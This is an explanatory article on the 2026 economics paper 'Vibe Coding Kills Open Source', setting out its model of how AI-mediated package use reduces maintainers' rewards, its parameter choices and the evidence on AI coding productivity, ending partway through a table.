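# "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source": the 2026 economics paper, its model, its evidence and its reception

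## The paper, its authors and how open-source maintainers are paid

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* is an economics paper that Miklós Koren, Gábor Békés, Julian Hinz and Aaron Lohmann released as a preprint in January 2026. Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use, change and share under its licence. Most commercial programs contain some of it, and many of its maintainers work for little or no pay. The four economists ask what happens to its supply when AI agents choose and use it instead of human programmers. They conclude that programming gets cheaper but maintainers lose the contact with users that used to reward them, and that the second effect is larger under the traditional ways of gaining from open source.

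### Packages, registries and maintainers

Programmers seldom write a whole program themselves. Much of a typical web application consists of packages (or libraries), reusable pieces of software for common jobs such as fetching data from a server or showing a calendar. When a program uses a package, programmers call that package a dependency. Packages have dependencies too, so the total grows quickly. Sam Learner, in *After the vibe-code revolution, who’s going to pick up the garbage*, a July 2026 article for the *Financial Times*'s weekend magazine, reports that the newspaper's own app depends on more than 2,000 packages. Its developers probably chose only a small fraction of them directly.

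Programmers get packages from registries, which are public catalogues that software can download from automatically. The main registry for JavaScript, the programming language of the web, is npm. When a programmer types a short command with a package's name, npm downloads that package and everything it depends on. The registry also publishes download counts, which rise whenever any machine fetches a copy, including the automated systems that companies use to rebuild and test their programs many times a day. A package with a million weekly downloads may therefore have far fewer than a million users, and most of them may never have heard of it because npm installed it along with another package.

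The code usually sits on GitHub, a platform that Microsoft bought in 2018. Anyone with an account can open an "issue", which is a public report of a fault or a request for a feature, or a "pull request", which is a proposed change to the code. Someone in charge of the project reads and discusses the pull request, then merges it or turns it down. Users who like a project can give it a star with one click. Stars usually come from people, so researchers use them as a rough measure of human attention.

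An open-source project is run by a maintainer, who fixes faults, reviews other people's changes and releases new versions. Daniel Stenberg does this for cURL, a tool for moving data between machines. It first came out in 1996 and now runs in phones, cars, televisions and printers. The project's maintainers estimate that its core component has more than 20 billion installations. Its website lists more than 3,000 contributors, yet Stenberg told Learner that he has long been the only person working on it full time, and that the volunteers come and go. Stenberg is fortunate that cURL is famous enough to attract money. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a warning from writers for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, that many projects lack reliable funding for upkeep.

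Open-source software needs constant maintenance because browsers and operating systems change, and people find security holes in code that looked fine for years. In a podcast interview on 2 April 2026, Practical AI's *Agentic Coding and the Economics of Open Source* (2026), Koren said that if everybody stopped contributing to open source today, the software would get worse because nobody would fix the faults discovered later. A threat to maintainers is therefore a threat to existing packages as well as future ones.

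### What maintainers get for work they give away

An open-source licence lets anyone take the code for free, so a maintainer's reward has to come from something other than selling copies. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole gave what is still the standard account in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002). A programmer who contributes to a public project gives up time now in the hope of later gaining job offers, a stake in a company, easier access to investors or the regard of other programmers. In each case the code is a signal from which strangers can judge the programmer's ability. Lerner and Tirole argued that the incentive is stronger when the work is more visible to the people whose opinion matters. The idea that visibility is the reward comes from this account, and the 2026 paper's argument depends on it.

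A few months before interviewing at the *Financial Times*, for example, Learner released a free tool that traces the path of water down rivers, and the journalist credits its success with landing the job. The signal is valuable enough that some people try to fake it. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, thinks many of the people who send low-effort changes to that project just want to write "Python contributor" on their CV.

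Open-source maintainers earn money in several ways. Some sell consulting, usually to people who used the package, wanted more from it and found out who wrote it. Others give away the core and sell extras. Koren explained to Practical AI that the makers of Tailwind CSS, a popular package for styling web pages, sell a premium product on the project's website, so they need people to visit the site. Maintainers also commonly offer the code for free and charge customers for hosting it.

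In *The value of open source*, the developer Bleasel (2026) lists five things that give an open-source project its value: the hosted version, the trust that comes from being able to read the code, the freedom to fix it, the community around it, and the maintainers, who have spent years on the problem. To people who ask why anyone should still publish code that an agent could rebuild in a week, Bleasel replies that copying was never hard. For example, the licence of Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites, has always allowed the internet company Cloudflare to make its own version. That seems right about copying, but it is less reassuring about the community, which depends on people taking part.

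Some maintainers receive donations or grants. GitHub lets users sponsor maintainers, npm packages can carry a link that asks for funds, and foundations give grants to projects they regard as infrastructure. Some firms also employ maintainers. Rich Harris wrote Svelte, another web framework, while working as a graphics editor at *The New York Times*. Since 2021 the cloud company Vercel has employed Harris, who maintains Svelte with its support. A 2024 survey by Sam Boysel, Frank Nagle and colleagues estimated that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' time.

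These routes differ a good deal in how much they depend on engagement, meaning contact with human users that maintainers can turn into income, reputation or help. A good bug report, for example, saves the maintainer work. Reputation, consulting and extras sold on a website all require somebody to read the documentation, notice a name or ask a question. A grant, or a salary from a firm that relies on the package, requires much less engagement, though popularity probably still influences who gets the grant or the job offer.

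Koren and colleagues combine all of this into a single quantity, the reward per user, which is what a developer gains, in money or otherwise, from each user of a package. Koren defends this simplification by arguing that whatever developers care about is roughly proportional to the human attention they get. Koren also told Practical AI that an open-source project needs an enormous number of users because it collects so little from each, whereas a seller of proprietary software can do well with a handful of rich clients.

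This description seems fair for a hobbyist or a small company like the one behind Tailwind. It is a poor fit for an engineer whose employer needs the package to keep working, and Koren acknowledged that projects with a big corporate sponsor might be different. The more open source depends on such engineers, the less the paper's main result applies.

### What "vibe coding" means here

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a social media post in February 2025. He described telling a language model what to build and accepting whatever it wrote, until one could "forget that the code even exists". As the term spread, its meaning broadened. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025), a study of more than eight hours of video of people working this way, applies it to developers who produce code mainly by interacting with a language model and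 seldom write it directly. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objects to the broader use, arguing that vibe coding and AI-assisted programming overlap but are distinct.

Koren and colleagues use "vibe coding" broadly, to mean that an AI agent selects open-source packages and assembles them into a program, often without the user reading documentation, reporting bugs or otherwise dealing with the maintainers. The important distinction is between direct use of a package, where a person reads its documentation and deals with its project, and AI-mediated use, where an agent does so instead. Karpathy would not call it vibe coding if a careful engineer checked every line the agent produced. But if the agent picked the packages and the engineer never opened their websites, the maintainers would lose as much contact as they would if the user were a complete novice.

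So the wide definition of "vibe coding" suits the argument, even if the term irritates people. Koren agreed on the podcast that it sounds negative, and said the group chose it because it is the term people use.

### The authors and their argument

Koren and Békés are economists at Central European University in Vienna; RePEc, a catalogue of economists and their papers, also lists Békés at an economics institute in Budapest. Hinz works at Bielefeld University and the Kiel Institute for the World Economy, and Lohmann at the Kiel Institute. The European Research Council funded the project. All four started out studying international trade. Trade economists have long used models of firms that make products of differing quality and compete for customers. Koren told Learner that the group began with such models and found the analogy not bad, since there may be little money in open source but every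 developer wants a popular package.

The four had already been studying where open-source developers live and how they work together. Koren recalled that a flood of posts in November or December 2025 prompted this paper. People were showing off apps they had vibe coded and inviting others to download them, and Koren wondered why anyone would when they could make their own version in half an hour. The paper addresses a slightly different worry. In its model, people who build their own software still use shared packages, and find it easier than before, but they stop dealing with the people who make those packages.

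"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" argues that AI agents make it easier to use existing packages and to build new software from them, which on its own would increase the number of projects. But agents also do the reading and asking that users once did, so maintainers get less engagement from the same number of users, and less of the reward that comes with it. Developers respond by starting fewer projects and releasing fewer of them as open source. Because packages are built from other packages, a smaller supply makes new software harder to build, which reduces the supply further. Where direct engagement is the only source of reward, the paper concludes, wider use of AI reduces both the number and the average quality of open-source packages and leaves users worse off despite the productivity gain. Keeping open source at its present size would then require major changes in how maintainers are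 paid.

The title states its claim without conditions. Békés shared a post on the social network Bluesky defending it. The post said the result needs only one condition, that direct and AI-mediated use of the same package are closer substitutes than two different packages are. It added that the group was sure of this but planned more work with data to confirm it. The condition is plausible, but the long-run result also assumes that the reward to maintainers falls in step with the share of users who still deal with projects directly, which theory alone cannot establish. "Kills" is also a strong word, because the model predicts a smaller stock of packages, which reaches zero only if direct use disappears altogether. Békés's own description of the work, "Theory paper with numbers and policy recs", is more accurate.

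### Versions of the paper

The authors submitted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 21 January 2026, though the text is dated 23 January. In February they also issued it, with the same abstract, as Discussion Paper 21145 of the London-based Centre for Economic Policy Research. The paper's entry in the EconPapers catalogue, last updated on 29 May 2026, lists no journal version. In August, *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, still cited the paper as a January 2026 equilibrium model.

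The evidence has changed more than the theory since January. In April Koren told Practical AI about "a new part of the paper", then unfinished, that tested which packages seven AI models would choose. By July Learner was describing experiments with six models as the researchers' findings. The January text contains no such experiments. Learner also quotes the paper's conclusion that open source "cannot survive widespread AI adoption" under the traditional business model, but that sentence was already in the January text, so the quotation isn't evidence of a newer draft. The formulas, parameter values and estimates of how much income maintainers must keep date from January. The findings about which packages AI models choose come from a podcast interview and a magazine article, neither of which gives the full method or a margin of error.

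## The model of the open-source market before AI

Koren and colleagues first describe an open-source market without AI, in which everyone uses packages directly, so that they can work out what AI changes. Developers decide whether to start a project, and whether to release it, by weighing their costs against the reward per user, π. Open-source packages have no prices, unlike the goods in the trade models the group started from, so the model needs another way to determine which packages get users and who bears the costs.

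### How users choose a package

Each user in the model needs a package for one job and picks the one with the highest score. The score is the package's quality, q, multiplied by a random number that represents how well the package suits that user. One team might want the smallest possible calendar package, for example, while another needs one that works in old browsers.

The random numbers follow a Fréchet distribution, which allows for occasional very large values. Economists like it because it gives a simple formula in which the probability that a user picks a package is proportional to q^σ. The exponent σ measures how readily users switch between packages. At σ = 1.5, the paper's preferred value, a package gets about 2.8 times as many users as a rival of half its quality. A higher σ would make quality matter more relative to personal fit.

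The number of users is fixed, so a package can gain a user only if another loses one. The formulas also set the size of the user base to 1, so π is both the reward per user and the total reward that all released packages share.

Users benefit from variety as well as quality, since having more packages to choose from makes a good fit more likely. Their welfare equals q̄ × u × m_s^(1/σ), where q̄ is the average quality of released packages, m_s is the number of them, and u is a productivity multiplier that equals 1 before AI. Doubling the number of packages at the same average quality therefore raises welfare by about 59%.

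### How developers decide what to build and release

A developer incurs a development cost, Φ, which is mainly time, before finding out how good the project is. Quality follows a Pareto distribution, in which most projects are low quality and a few are very high quality. The lowest possible quality is 1, and the chance that a project's quality exceeds x is x^(−γ). At γ = 3, one project in eight is more than twice as good as the minimum, and one in a thousand is more than ten times as good.

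The developer then decides whether to release the project. Releasing it adds a cost, τ, for packaging, documentation and upkeep. The developer releases the project if it would attract enough users for the reward to cover τ. Otherwise, the developer earns nothing from it and loses the development cost. Developers therefore release every project above a certain quality and none below it.

People keep starting projects until their expected profit after paying τ falls to Φ. Economists call this free entry. It means developers as a group break even, because the gains of the successful ones equal the losses of the rest.

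The assumption that an unreleased project earns nothing seems too strong. Many programmers write a tool because they need it, and would write it even if nobody else saw it. The more projects start that way, the less the number of projects should depend on the reward from users.

### What comes from trade theory

Krugman wrote *Scale Economies, Product Differentiation, and the Pattern of Trade* (1980) to explain why industrial countries sell each other different versions of the same kinds of goods, which the standard theory of the time did not account for well. The committee for the economics Nobel Prize (2008) named economies of scale, monopoly power and demand for variety as the common elements of Krugman's work. The open-source model keeps economies of scale and demand for variety. A package takes the same work to write whether ten people use it or ten million, and users want many packages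 to choose from. In Krugman's model, monopoly power lets a firm charge more than its product costs to make. An open-source maintainer charges nothing, so π replaces the profit margin.

The element of luck comes from Melitz's *The Impact of Trade on Intra-Industry Reallocations and Aggregate Industry Productivity* (2003), which extended Krugman's model to firms that differ in productivity. In Melitz's model, a firm pays to enter an industry before it knows how productive it will be. Once it finds out, it decides whether to pay again to export. A developer deciding whether to release a finished project faces much the same choice.

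The totals in Melitz's model match those of a Krugman model with identical firms of average productivity, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Similarly, in the open-source version, one needs only the number of released packages and their average quality to calculate user welfare.

Koren and colleagues then add a feedback loop between existing packages and new ones, which they call "software begets software". The development cost, Φ, equals κ^(1−β) divided by user welfare to the power β, where κ is the cost of labour and β is the weight of existing software in making new software. At β = 1/3, a stock of packages that is 1% more useful cuts the development cost by about a third of 1%. Under this standard form, called Cobb–Douglas, software can never completely replace human work. They defend this assumption by citing survey evidence that experienced developers who use AI agents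 keep control of design.

### The equilibrium in numbers

The market is in equilibrium when users have picked their favourite packages, no developer regrets releasing or holding back a project, and nobody expects to gain by starting another project. If γ is larger than σ, exactly one equilibrium exists. Three main formulas describe it.

Variety, the number of released projects: m_s = π / (τΛ^σ)

Entry, the number of developed projects: m = [σ/(γ − σ)] × π / (ΦΛ^σ)

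Average quality of released projects: q̄ = Λ^(1+σ/γ) × (τm/π)^(1/γ)

The quantity Λ^σ is shorthand for γ/(γ − σ). With Pareto quality, the average released project earns Λ^σ times as much as the weakest, wherever the cutoff lies. The weakest earns exactly τ, which leaves its developer indifferent about releasing it. At the preferred values Λ^σ is 2, so the average project earns 2τ. Dividing the total reward π by 2τ gives the number of projects the market can support.

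The number of developed projects, m, does not appear in the formula for variety. When more people write software, competition for users increases and the cutoff rises until the number of released projects is the same as before. The extra effort raises average quality instead.

The formula for entry simplifies to m = (σ/γ) × π/Φ, which means that a fraction σ/γ of the total reward pays for development and the rest pays for release. At the preferred values, each share is half.

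An example with invented numbers, which do not come from the paper, makes this easier to follow. Let the total reward π be 100, the sharing cost τ 10 and the development cost Φ 2, with γ = 3 and σ = 1.5. Developers then start 25 projects and release 5 of them. They spend 25 × 2 = 50 on development and 5 × 10 = 50 on release, so their costs of 100 equal their rewards of 100. (Anyone bothered by the small numbers can read the projects and the total amounts of money in thousands.)

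The average released project earns 20 and has 10 left after the sharing cost. Since only one project in five is released, a developer starting out can expect 10 ÷ 5 = 2, which equals the development cost. The cutoff quality is about 1.71 and the average quality of released projects is about 2.71, on a scale where the worst possible project scores 1.

If the reward rises by 10%, from 100 to 110, developers start 28.2 projects and release 5.5. The number started rises by more than 10% because the larger and better stock of packages lowers the cost of development from 2 to about 1.95. If the cost had stayed at 2, developers would have started 27.5 projects, a rise of 10%.

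The general rule at β = 1/3, γ = 3 and σ = 1.5 is that entry rises by 1.25% for each 1% of extra reward and by 0.375% for each 1% of extra productivity. Both numbers come out of one line of arithmetic. For small percentage changes, the formulas for entry and development cost combine into:

8/9 × change in entry = 10/9 × change in reward + 1/3 × change in productivity

The left side has 8/9 instead of 1 because of the feedback loop in which new projects make later ones easier to build. Reward has a larger coefficient than productivity because it pays developers directly, whereas productivity helps them only through the third of their inputs that is existing software. Entry therefore responds 3.3 times as strongly to the reward as to productivity, and this ratio accounts for most of the paper's pessimism about AI.

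### Where the parameter values come from

Koren and colleagues base β on estimates of how much software and labour each contribute to firms' output. The estimates for labour are between 0.6 and 0.7, and those for software and other intangible assets in information-technology firms range from 0.03 to 0.36. The paper takes the intangible contribution to be about half that of labour and sets β to 1/3. It also tries 2/3 as an upper bound, because roughly two-thirds of developers' effort goes into writing and optimising code, where packages help most.

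There are no direct estimates of σ for open source. The value of 1.5 comes from a 2005 study by Matthew Clements and Hiroshi Ohashi of how the variety of available games affected demand for consoles in the United States between 1994 and 2002. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" treats this value as an upper bound, on the grounds that packages are harder to substitute for each other than games are. This is debatable, because two packages that parse the same file format may be more alike than any two games, although replacing one with the other in a finished program can take a lot of work. The value of σ matters more once AI enters the model, because the argument depends on σ being smaller than θ, the corresponding parameter for switching between direct and AI-mediated use.

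The value of γ comes from data on how unequal open-source projects are. Of about 125 million GitHub repositories (project folders), only about 10.3 million have at least one star. Just 392,828 projects appear as a dependency of another. Many of the rest are probably coursework or personal experiments that nobody meant to offer as packages, so the figures exaggerate how often serious projects fail. Still, the most heavily used group is small. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026), an analysis of sixteen registries, covered the packages that other software depends on most with only 5,682 repositories.

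In the model, the number of users per package also follows a Pareto distribution, with exponent γ/σ. To estimate the exponent, the paper ranks projects by their stars and plots rank against stars on logarithmic scales. A Pareto distribution gives a straight line on this plot, and the line's steepness is the exponent. The slope is 1.08 in the full sample but about 2 in the top tenth, so the estimate depends heavily on which projects are included. Doubling the minimum number of stars leaves nearly half as many projects if the slope is 1.08, and a quarter as many if it is 2.

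The paper uses a slope of 2, which together with σ = 1.5 gives γ = 3. This calibration fits the most popular tenth of projects but not the full range. That is defensible if the leading packages matter most, but it spreads users more evenly across packages than the full sample suggests. By the Pareto formula, the top tenth of released packages would have about 32% of users at a slope of 2 and about 84% at a slope of 1.08.

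The choice also changes the running example. At a slope of 1.08, Λ^σ rises from 2 to 13.5, developers start about 46 projects instead of 25, and the number released falls from 5 to 0.74. The paper sets κ and τ to match the observed number of packages and the share that developers release. This can correct such errors in the totals, but it also means that a good match with those totals is not evidence for the model.

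The argument about AI depends on the percentage responses, which vary much less across the sets of values in the table. They all follow from the paper's formulas, but the paper does not report the rows below the first.

| Parameter values | Change in entry per 1% of reward | Change in entry per 1% of productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: β = 1/3, γ = 3, σ = 1.5 | 1.25% | 0.375% |
| Existing software counts for more: β = 2/3 | 1.57% | 0.86% |
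| Packages harder to substitute: σ = 1, γ = 2 | 1.40% | 0.40% |
| Packages easier to substitute: σ = 2.5, γ = 5 | 1.14% | 0.36% |
| Slope from the full sample: γ = 1.62 | 1.28% | 0.42% |

Only β, the share of existing software in the inputs to new software, makes much difference. If β is two-thirds, the response to productivity more than doubles but is still only about half the response to reward.

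A subtler problem is that the slope changes. The model's result that more entry leaves variety unchanged depends on a Pareto distribution, which has the same slope everywhere. In the data, the line gets steeper towards the top. If the model included this, then as competition pushed the cutoff up, the average released project would earn a smaller multiple of what the weakest one earns, and the same total reward could support more projects. Extra entry would then add some variety, so the result that it adds exactly none is best read as a mathematical convenience.

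Stars are an imperfect measure of use. Shen, Sood and Weitzel bought stars for the repositories of randomly chosen new Python packages and found no discernible effect on downloads or developers' activity. Star counts are also biased towards projects that people see. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that some packages are infrastructure, which a lot of other software depends on but few people visit, but their model lets packages differ only in quality.

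### Does the market supply too little open source?

According to the paper's Theorem 1, developers start too few projects even before AI if they capture less than the full value a user gets (π < q̄u). This condition surely holds for software that people give away. "Too few" means fewer than a planner would choose to maximize user welfare minus development costs.

In the paper's short proof, developers collect π from each user, but users gain more than that, and entry rises with π. A developer paid the full social value would therefore have a stronger incentive to start a project, so the market falls short of the planner's choice.

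This leaves out the users that a new package takes from existing ones. Its developer counts them as a gain, although society gains nothing from the transfer. The paper's introduction mentions this business-stealing effect, but the proof never subtracts it. In the standard theory, the effect works in the opposite direction. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) showed that too many firms enter when they sell identical products above cost and each newcomer reduces the sales of the others. In one of its examples, seven firms enter in one case where three would be best, and twenty-six enter in another where eight would be best.

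Variety can reverse this because a firm with a new kind of product benefits customers by more than it collects from them, which makes its private reward too small. Dixit and Stiglitz, among others, showed in the 1970s that such markets can have too few products. Mankiw and Whinston found that variety always outweighs business stealing under a common set of assumptions from Michael Spence, in which demand has a constant elasticity, but not always under others. Demand in the open-source model has a similar form to Spence's, which favours the paper's conclusion. But business stealing is also unusually strong in the model, because the number of users is constant and every user of a new package comes from an old one.

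The paper does not carry out a direct test, but its formulas allow one. In the running example, suppose the planner adds 1% more projects. Total reward remains 100 and developers still release 5 projects, so neither affects the comparison. Development spending, initially 50, rises by about 0.44, slightly less than 1%, because the feedback loop makes each project a little cheaper. Average quality rises by a third of 1%, and user welfare rises with it by the same proportion. The extra projects are worth their cost if a third of 1% of the software's value to users exceeds 0.44. That value must therefore be more than about 133, a third more than the total reward.

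Open source almost certainly meets this condition. The paper puts development costs at about 0.1% of the value to users, which would make the software in the example worth 50,000. Theorem 1 therefore seems right for realistic numbers, even though its proof skips the step that could have made it wrong. Taken literally, however, the same formulas would have the planner start about 43,000 times as many projects as the market does, so their estimate of the shortfall is not a sound basis for policy.

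Radio is a useful comparison because listeners pay nothing and advertisers pay stations according to audience size. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* (Berry and Waldfogel, 1999) used data on 135 US metropolitan markets to estimate that free entry cost stations and advertisers 45% of the industry's revenue. *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2016) found that a planner who cared only about stations and advertisers would close 50% to 60% of stations in most formats. Both calculations leave out the value of free programming to listeners. Berry and Waldfogel (1999) estimated that the number of stations would be about right if extra programming were worth about three times as much to listeners as the extra listeners were worth to advertisers. The case for more open source also depends on benefits that nobody pays for. Relative to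 what producers earn, these benefits are probably much larger in open source than in radio, though a near-copy of an existing package may add very little.

The theorem also treats "too few projects started" as equivalent to "too few packages released". That does not follow from the model, where the number of packages released does not depend on the number of projects started. A planner who paid people to start more projects, and changed nothing else, would get better packages but no more of them. The paper's examples of support are GitHub Sponsors, which would raise π, and foundation grants for infrastructure, which would lower Φ. By the paper's formulas, sponsorship would increase both the number of packages and their quality, while grants that only make development cheaper would improve only quality.

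## How AI agents lower the cost of using and building on packages

Koren and colleagues bring AI into the model by letting each user choose, after picking a package, whether to use it directly or through an AI agent. This choice depends on how productive the agent is compared with direct use, and on which of the two suits the user better. The package's quality does not affect the choice, because the package is the same either way.

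### Choosing between direct use and an agent

ζ (zeta) is the productivity of AI-mediated use relative to direct use. At 0 there is no agent, at 1 the two ways of working are equally good on average, and above 1 the agent is better on average. Each user also draws a random number for each way of working, from the same Fréchet family that determines how well packages suit people. For example, someone who knows a package well may be faster without an agent, while a newcomer may struggle without one.

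The parameter θ measures how closely the two ways substitute for each other. When θ is high, the random numbers vary little, so nearly everybody picks whichever way is better on average.

AI-mediated share: v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

Productivity multiplier: u = (1 − v)^(−1/θ)

If θ is 3 and the agent is about a third more productive than direct use, then ζ^θ is about 2.33, v is 2.33/3.33, or 70%, and u is 0.3^(−1/3), or 1.49. The average user gets 49% more out of a package of given quality, although the agent is only 33% better on average. The gain is larger because each user chooses whichever option suits them better, so the 30% who stay with direct use lose nothing.

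This option value is large. At θ = 3, an agent with no average advantage would still raise u to 1.26, because people could pick the better of two methods that are equally good on average. That gain depends entirely on the assumed spread of the random numbers.

At θ = 10, an agent needs to be only 9% more productive for adoption to reach the same 70% of users, and u is then 1.13. The same adoption rate can therefore reflect a gain of 49% or 13%, depending on θ.

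Programmers took up AI very quickly, which could mean that the tools improved enormously or that people switch for a small advantage. For the AI-mediated share to go from 1% to 70%, agents must become about six times as productive if θ is 3, but only 1.7 times as productive if θ is 10. Koren and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and call it crucial to find out which explanation is right. If agents are very useful, cheaper development offsets more of the damage to maintainers' rewards.

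To measure the effect of agents, one has to compare similar people with and without access to them. Comparing people who use agents with people who don't would not show the effect, because each group has picked what suits it and, under these random draws, both end up equally productive on average.

### The short-run gain

Theorem 2 describes a market in which developers build software with AI but users still deal with projects directly, so the reward per user doesn't change. Development gets cheaper and more people start projects, which raises the quality cutoff.

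In the running example, developers started 25 projects at a development cost of 2 each and released 5. With v = 70% and θ = 3, they start 29.1 projects, 16% more, and still release 5. The average quality of released projects and user welfare both rise by 5%, with quality going from 2.71 to 2.85. The higher u directly cuts the development cost by about 12%. Better packages then make the next ones cheaper to build, bringing the total fall to 14%, from 2 to 1.72.

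The table shows how much of this depends on θ. All its figures follow from the paper's formulas, but the paper reports only the 1.49 multiplier and the direct 12% saving.

| θ | Agent's advantage needed for a 70% share | u | Projects started | Average quality and user welfare | Development cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 1.49 | +16% | +5% | −14% |
| 4 | 24% | 1.35 | +12% | +4% | −11% |
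| 10 | 9% | 1.13 | +5% | +2% | −4% |

The welfare gain is small because Theorem 2 applies the productivity multiplier only to developers. If users had agents too, and maintainers somehow kept their full reward, welfare in the first row would rise by 57% instead of 5%. Most of AI's benefit in this model therefore goes to people who use packages, and it comes with the loss of contact that Theorem 2 leaves out.

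It is also doubtful that this short run was ever a separate period. Koren and colleagues note that the "user" in their model is often a programmer writing a script or an internal tool. Programmers were the first to adopt AI, and they were also the people who used to read the documentation. Theorem 2 is more useful for isolating the effect of lower development costs than for describing an actual period such as 2024.

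### What the early experiments measured

The paper bases its θ on experiments with GitHub Copilot from when it was an autocomplete tool that suggested code as the programmer typed. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues had freelance programmers write a small web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for those without it. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues ran field experiments at three companies, giving Copilot to randomly chosen developers for their ordinary work. Those developers completed about 26% more tasks.

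Koren and colleagues summarise these results as productivity gains of 26% to 56%, but the 56%, from the web-server experiment, is a reduction in time. Someone who needs only 44% of the time can do about 126% more per hour. That experiment tested one short, self-contained job, so the 26% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary work with autocomplete.

A later randomised experiment, published in July 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the opposite effect. It covered 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they used AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster, as the blogger Dubach emphasises. In the model, users know which way of working is better for them, so access to an agent can never slow them down. If people misjudge this, v reflects what they believe about AI, and u calculated from v will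 be wrong. Sixteen developers using the tools of early 2025 are weak evidence about today's agents, but the problem of inferring usefulness from popularity remains.

### How much code AI writes

For evidence on adoption, the paper cites *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), in which Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions (self-contained blocks of code). Their human-written examples were mainly functions from 2018, before capable models existed. To get matching AI-written examples, they had one language model describe each function in English and another write code from the description.

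The version of Daniotti (2026) that *Science* published in January 2026 applied the detector to 31 million contributions by about 160,000 developers in six countries. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of US developers' Python functions, compared with 23% to 24% in Germany and France and 20% in India. When the study compared the same developers at different levels of AI use, an increase from none to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits (batches of changes saved to a project). Senior developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%, accounted for all of that gain, even though newcomers used AI more.

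Developers who used AI also tried 2.7% more new combinations of packages. The increase held when Daniotti counted only the 5,000 most common packages, and it modestly supports the idea that AI makes it easier to build on existing software. Errors in detecting AI-written code probably make all these effects look smaller than they are.

However, the 29% is a poor proxy for v. A programmer who accepts an autocomplete suggestion may well have chosen the package and read its documentation first, which is direct use in the model even if AI wrote the function. The share of code written by AI could therefore be far higher than the share of users maintainers have lost, at least for the years when AI coding mostly meant autocomplete.

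### From written code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone until a task is done. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

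Autocomplete raised weekly commits by about 40%. Adding supervised agents took the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous ones took it to 180%. The gains were smaller for measures closer to finished software. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. Supervised agents alone raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Developers might adopt tools when they are about to be busy, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but Docker, which packages software so that it runs anywhere, appeared to raise them by about 23%. Even if all of the Docker effect is spurious, most of the increase in commits attributed to AI tools remains. The estimate for releases is less certain because it covers only developers who had already released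 something in the preceding weeks, and because among supervised agents the effect was clear for Claude Code (29%) but indistinguishable from zero for the other two products.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide that it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so the two are needed in nearly fixed proportions. By their formula, unlimited output at one stage would raise output at the next by at most about 59% if human effort there stayed the same.

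That is a problem for the optimistic half of the open-source model, whose Cobb–Douglas form has an elasticity of 1, so the development cost keeps falling towards zero as u grows. The two elasticities aren't strictly comparable because they concern different inputs, but both affect how much more finished software results when code becomes easier to produce. If the lower one is more accurate, Theorem 2 overstates how much very capable agents would increase the supply of packages, which gives some support to the paper's pessimistic conclusion.

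The bottleneck may also move as agents take over more stages. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code's effect on early adopters rose sharply in late 2025, when Anthropic released a better model, and they think better models explain more of the increase than practice does. This corresponds to an increase in ζ in the economic model of "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source".

ζ has surely risen further since. METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original measurements had taken people eight hours or less, and models were advancing so rapidly that METR had to build new tasks. A time horizon does not measure ζ, which compares two ways of using the same package. Performance is also substantially lower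 when METR judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Still, an agent that works alone until a task is done is very different from the autocomplete tool behind the paper's estimates.

### More packages with smaller audiences

Theorem 2 predicts more projects but no increase in the number released, which appears to be wrong. The security company Socket reported in *AI has taken over open source* (May 2026) that AI was more than doubling the number of new packages published on npm each month. Its crude but clever detector looked for em dashes in README files, the pages that introduce packages. Normally about 5% of new packages would have them, but the share had passed 30%.

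Many of these packages may have no users, in which case they hardly count as variety. But there is a simpler explanation for the failed prediction. Theorem 2 holds the sharing cost τ fixed, and agents also write README files, tests and release notes. If τ fell by half in the running example and nothing else changed, developers would release 10 projects instead of 5. The quality cutoff would drop from 1.71 to 1.40 and average quality by 18%, yet users would be 30% better off because they would have twice the choice. (The paper does not report this case. Its text states that a higher τ increases entry, but its own formula has the opposite sign: halving τ increases entry by 9%.)

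The supply of apps has risen similarly, with less sign of a benefit. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. The model's assumption that extra variety always helps users looks doubtful when hardly anyone finds the extra items, though apps are not packages, and good ones may take longer than three months to find an audience.

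### Does a θ of 3 to 4 still hold?

Koren and colleagues calculate θ by putting an adoption share and a productivity gain into the formula for u. They get about 2.8, and use values of 3 and 4. The next table repeats the calculation with the gains described above. No study measured v alongside those gains, so the table uses three values of v. The table's results come from the paper's formula but do not appear in the paper.

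| Measured gain | θ if v = 50% | θ if v = 70% | θ if v = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, speed on one task: 126% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
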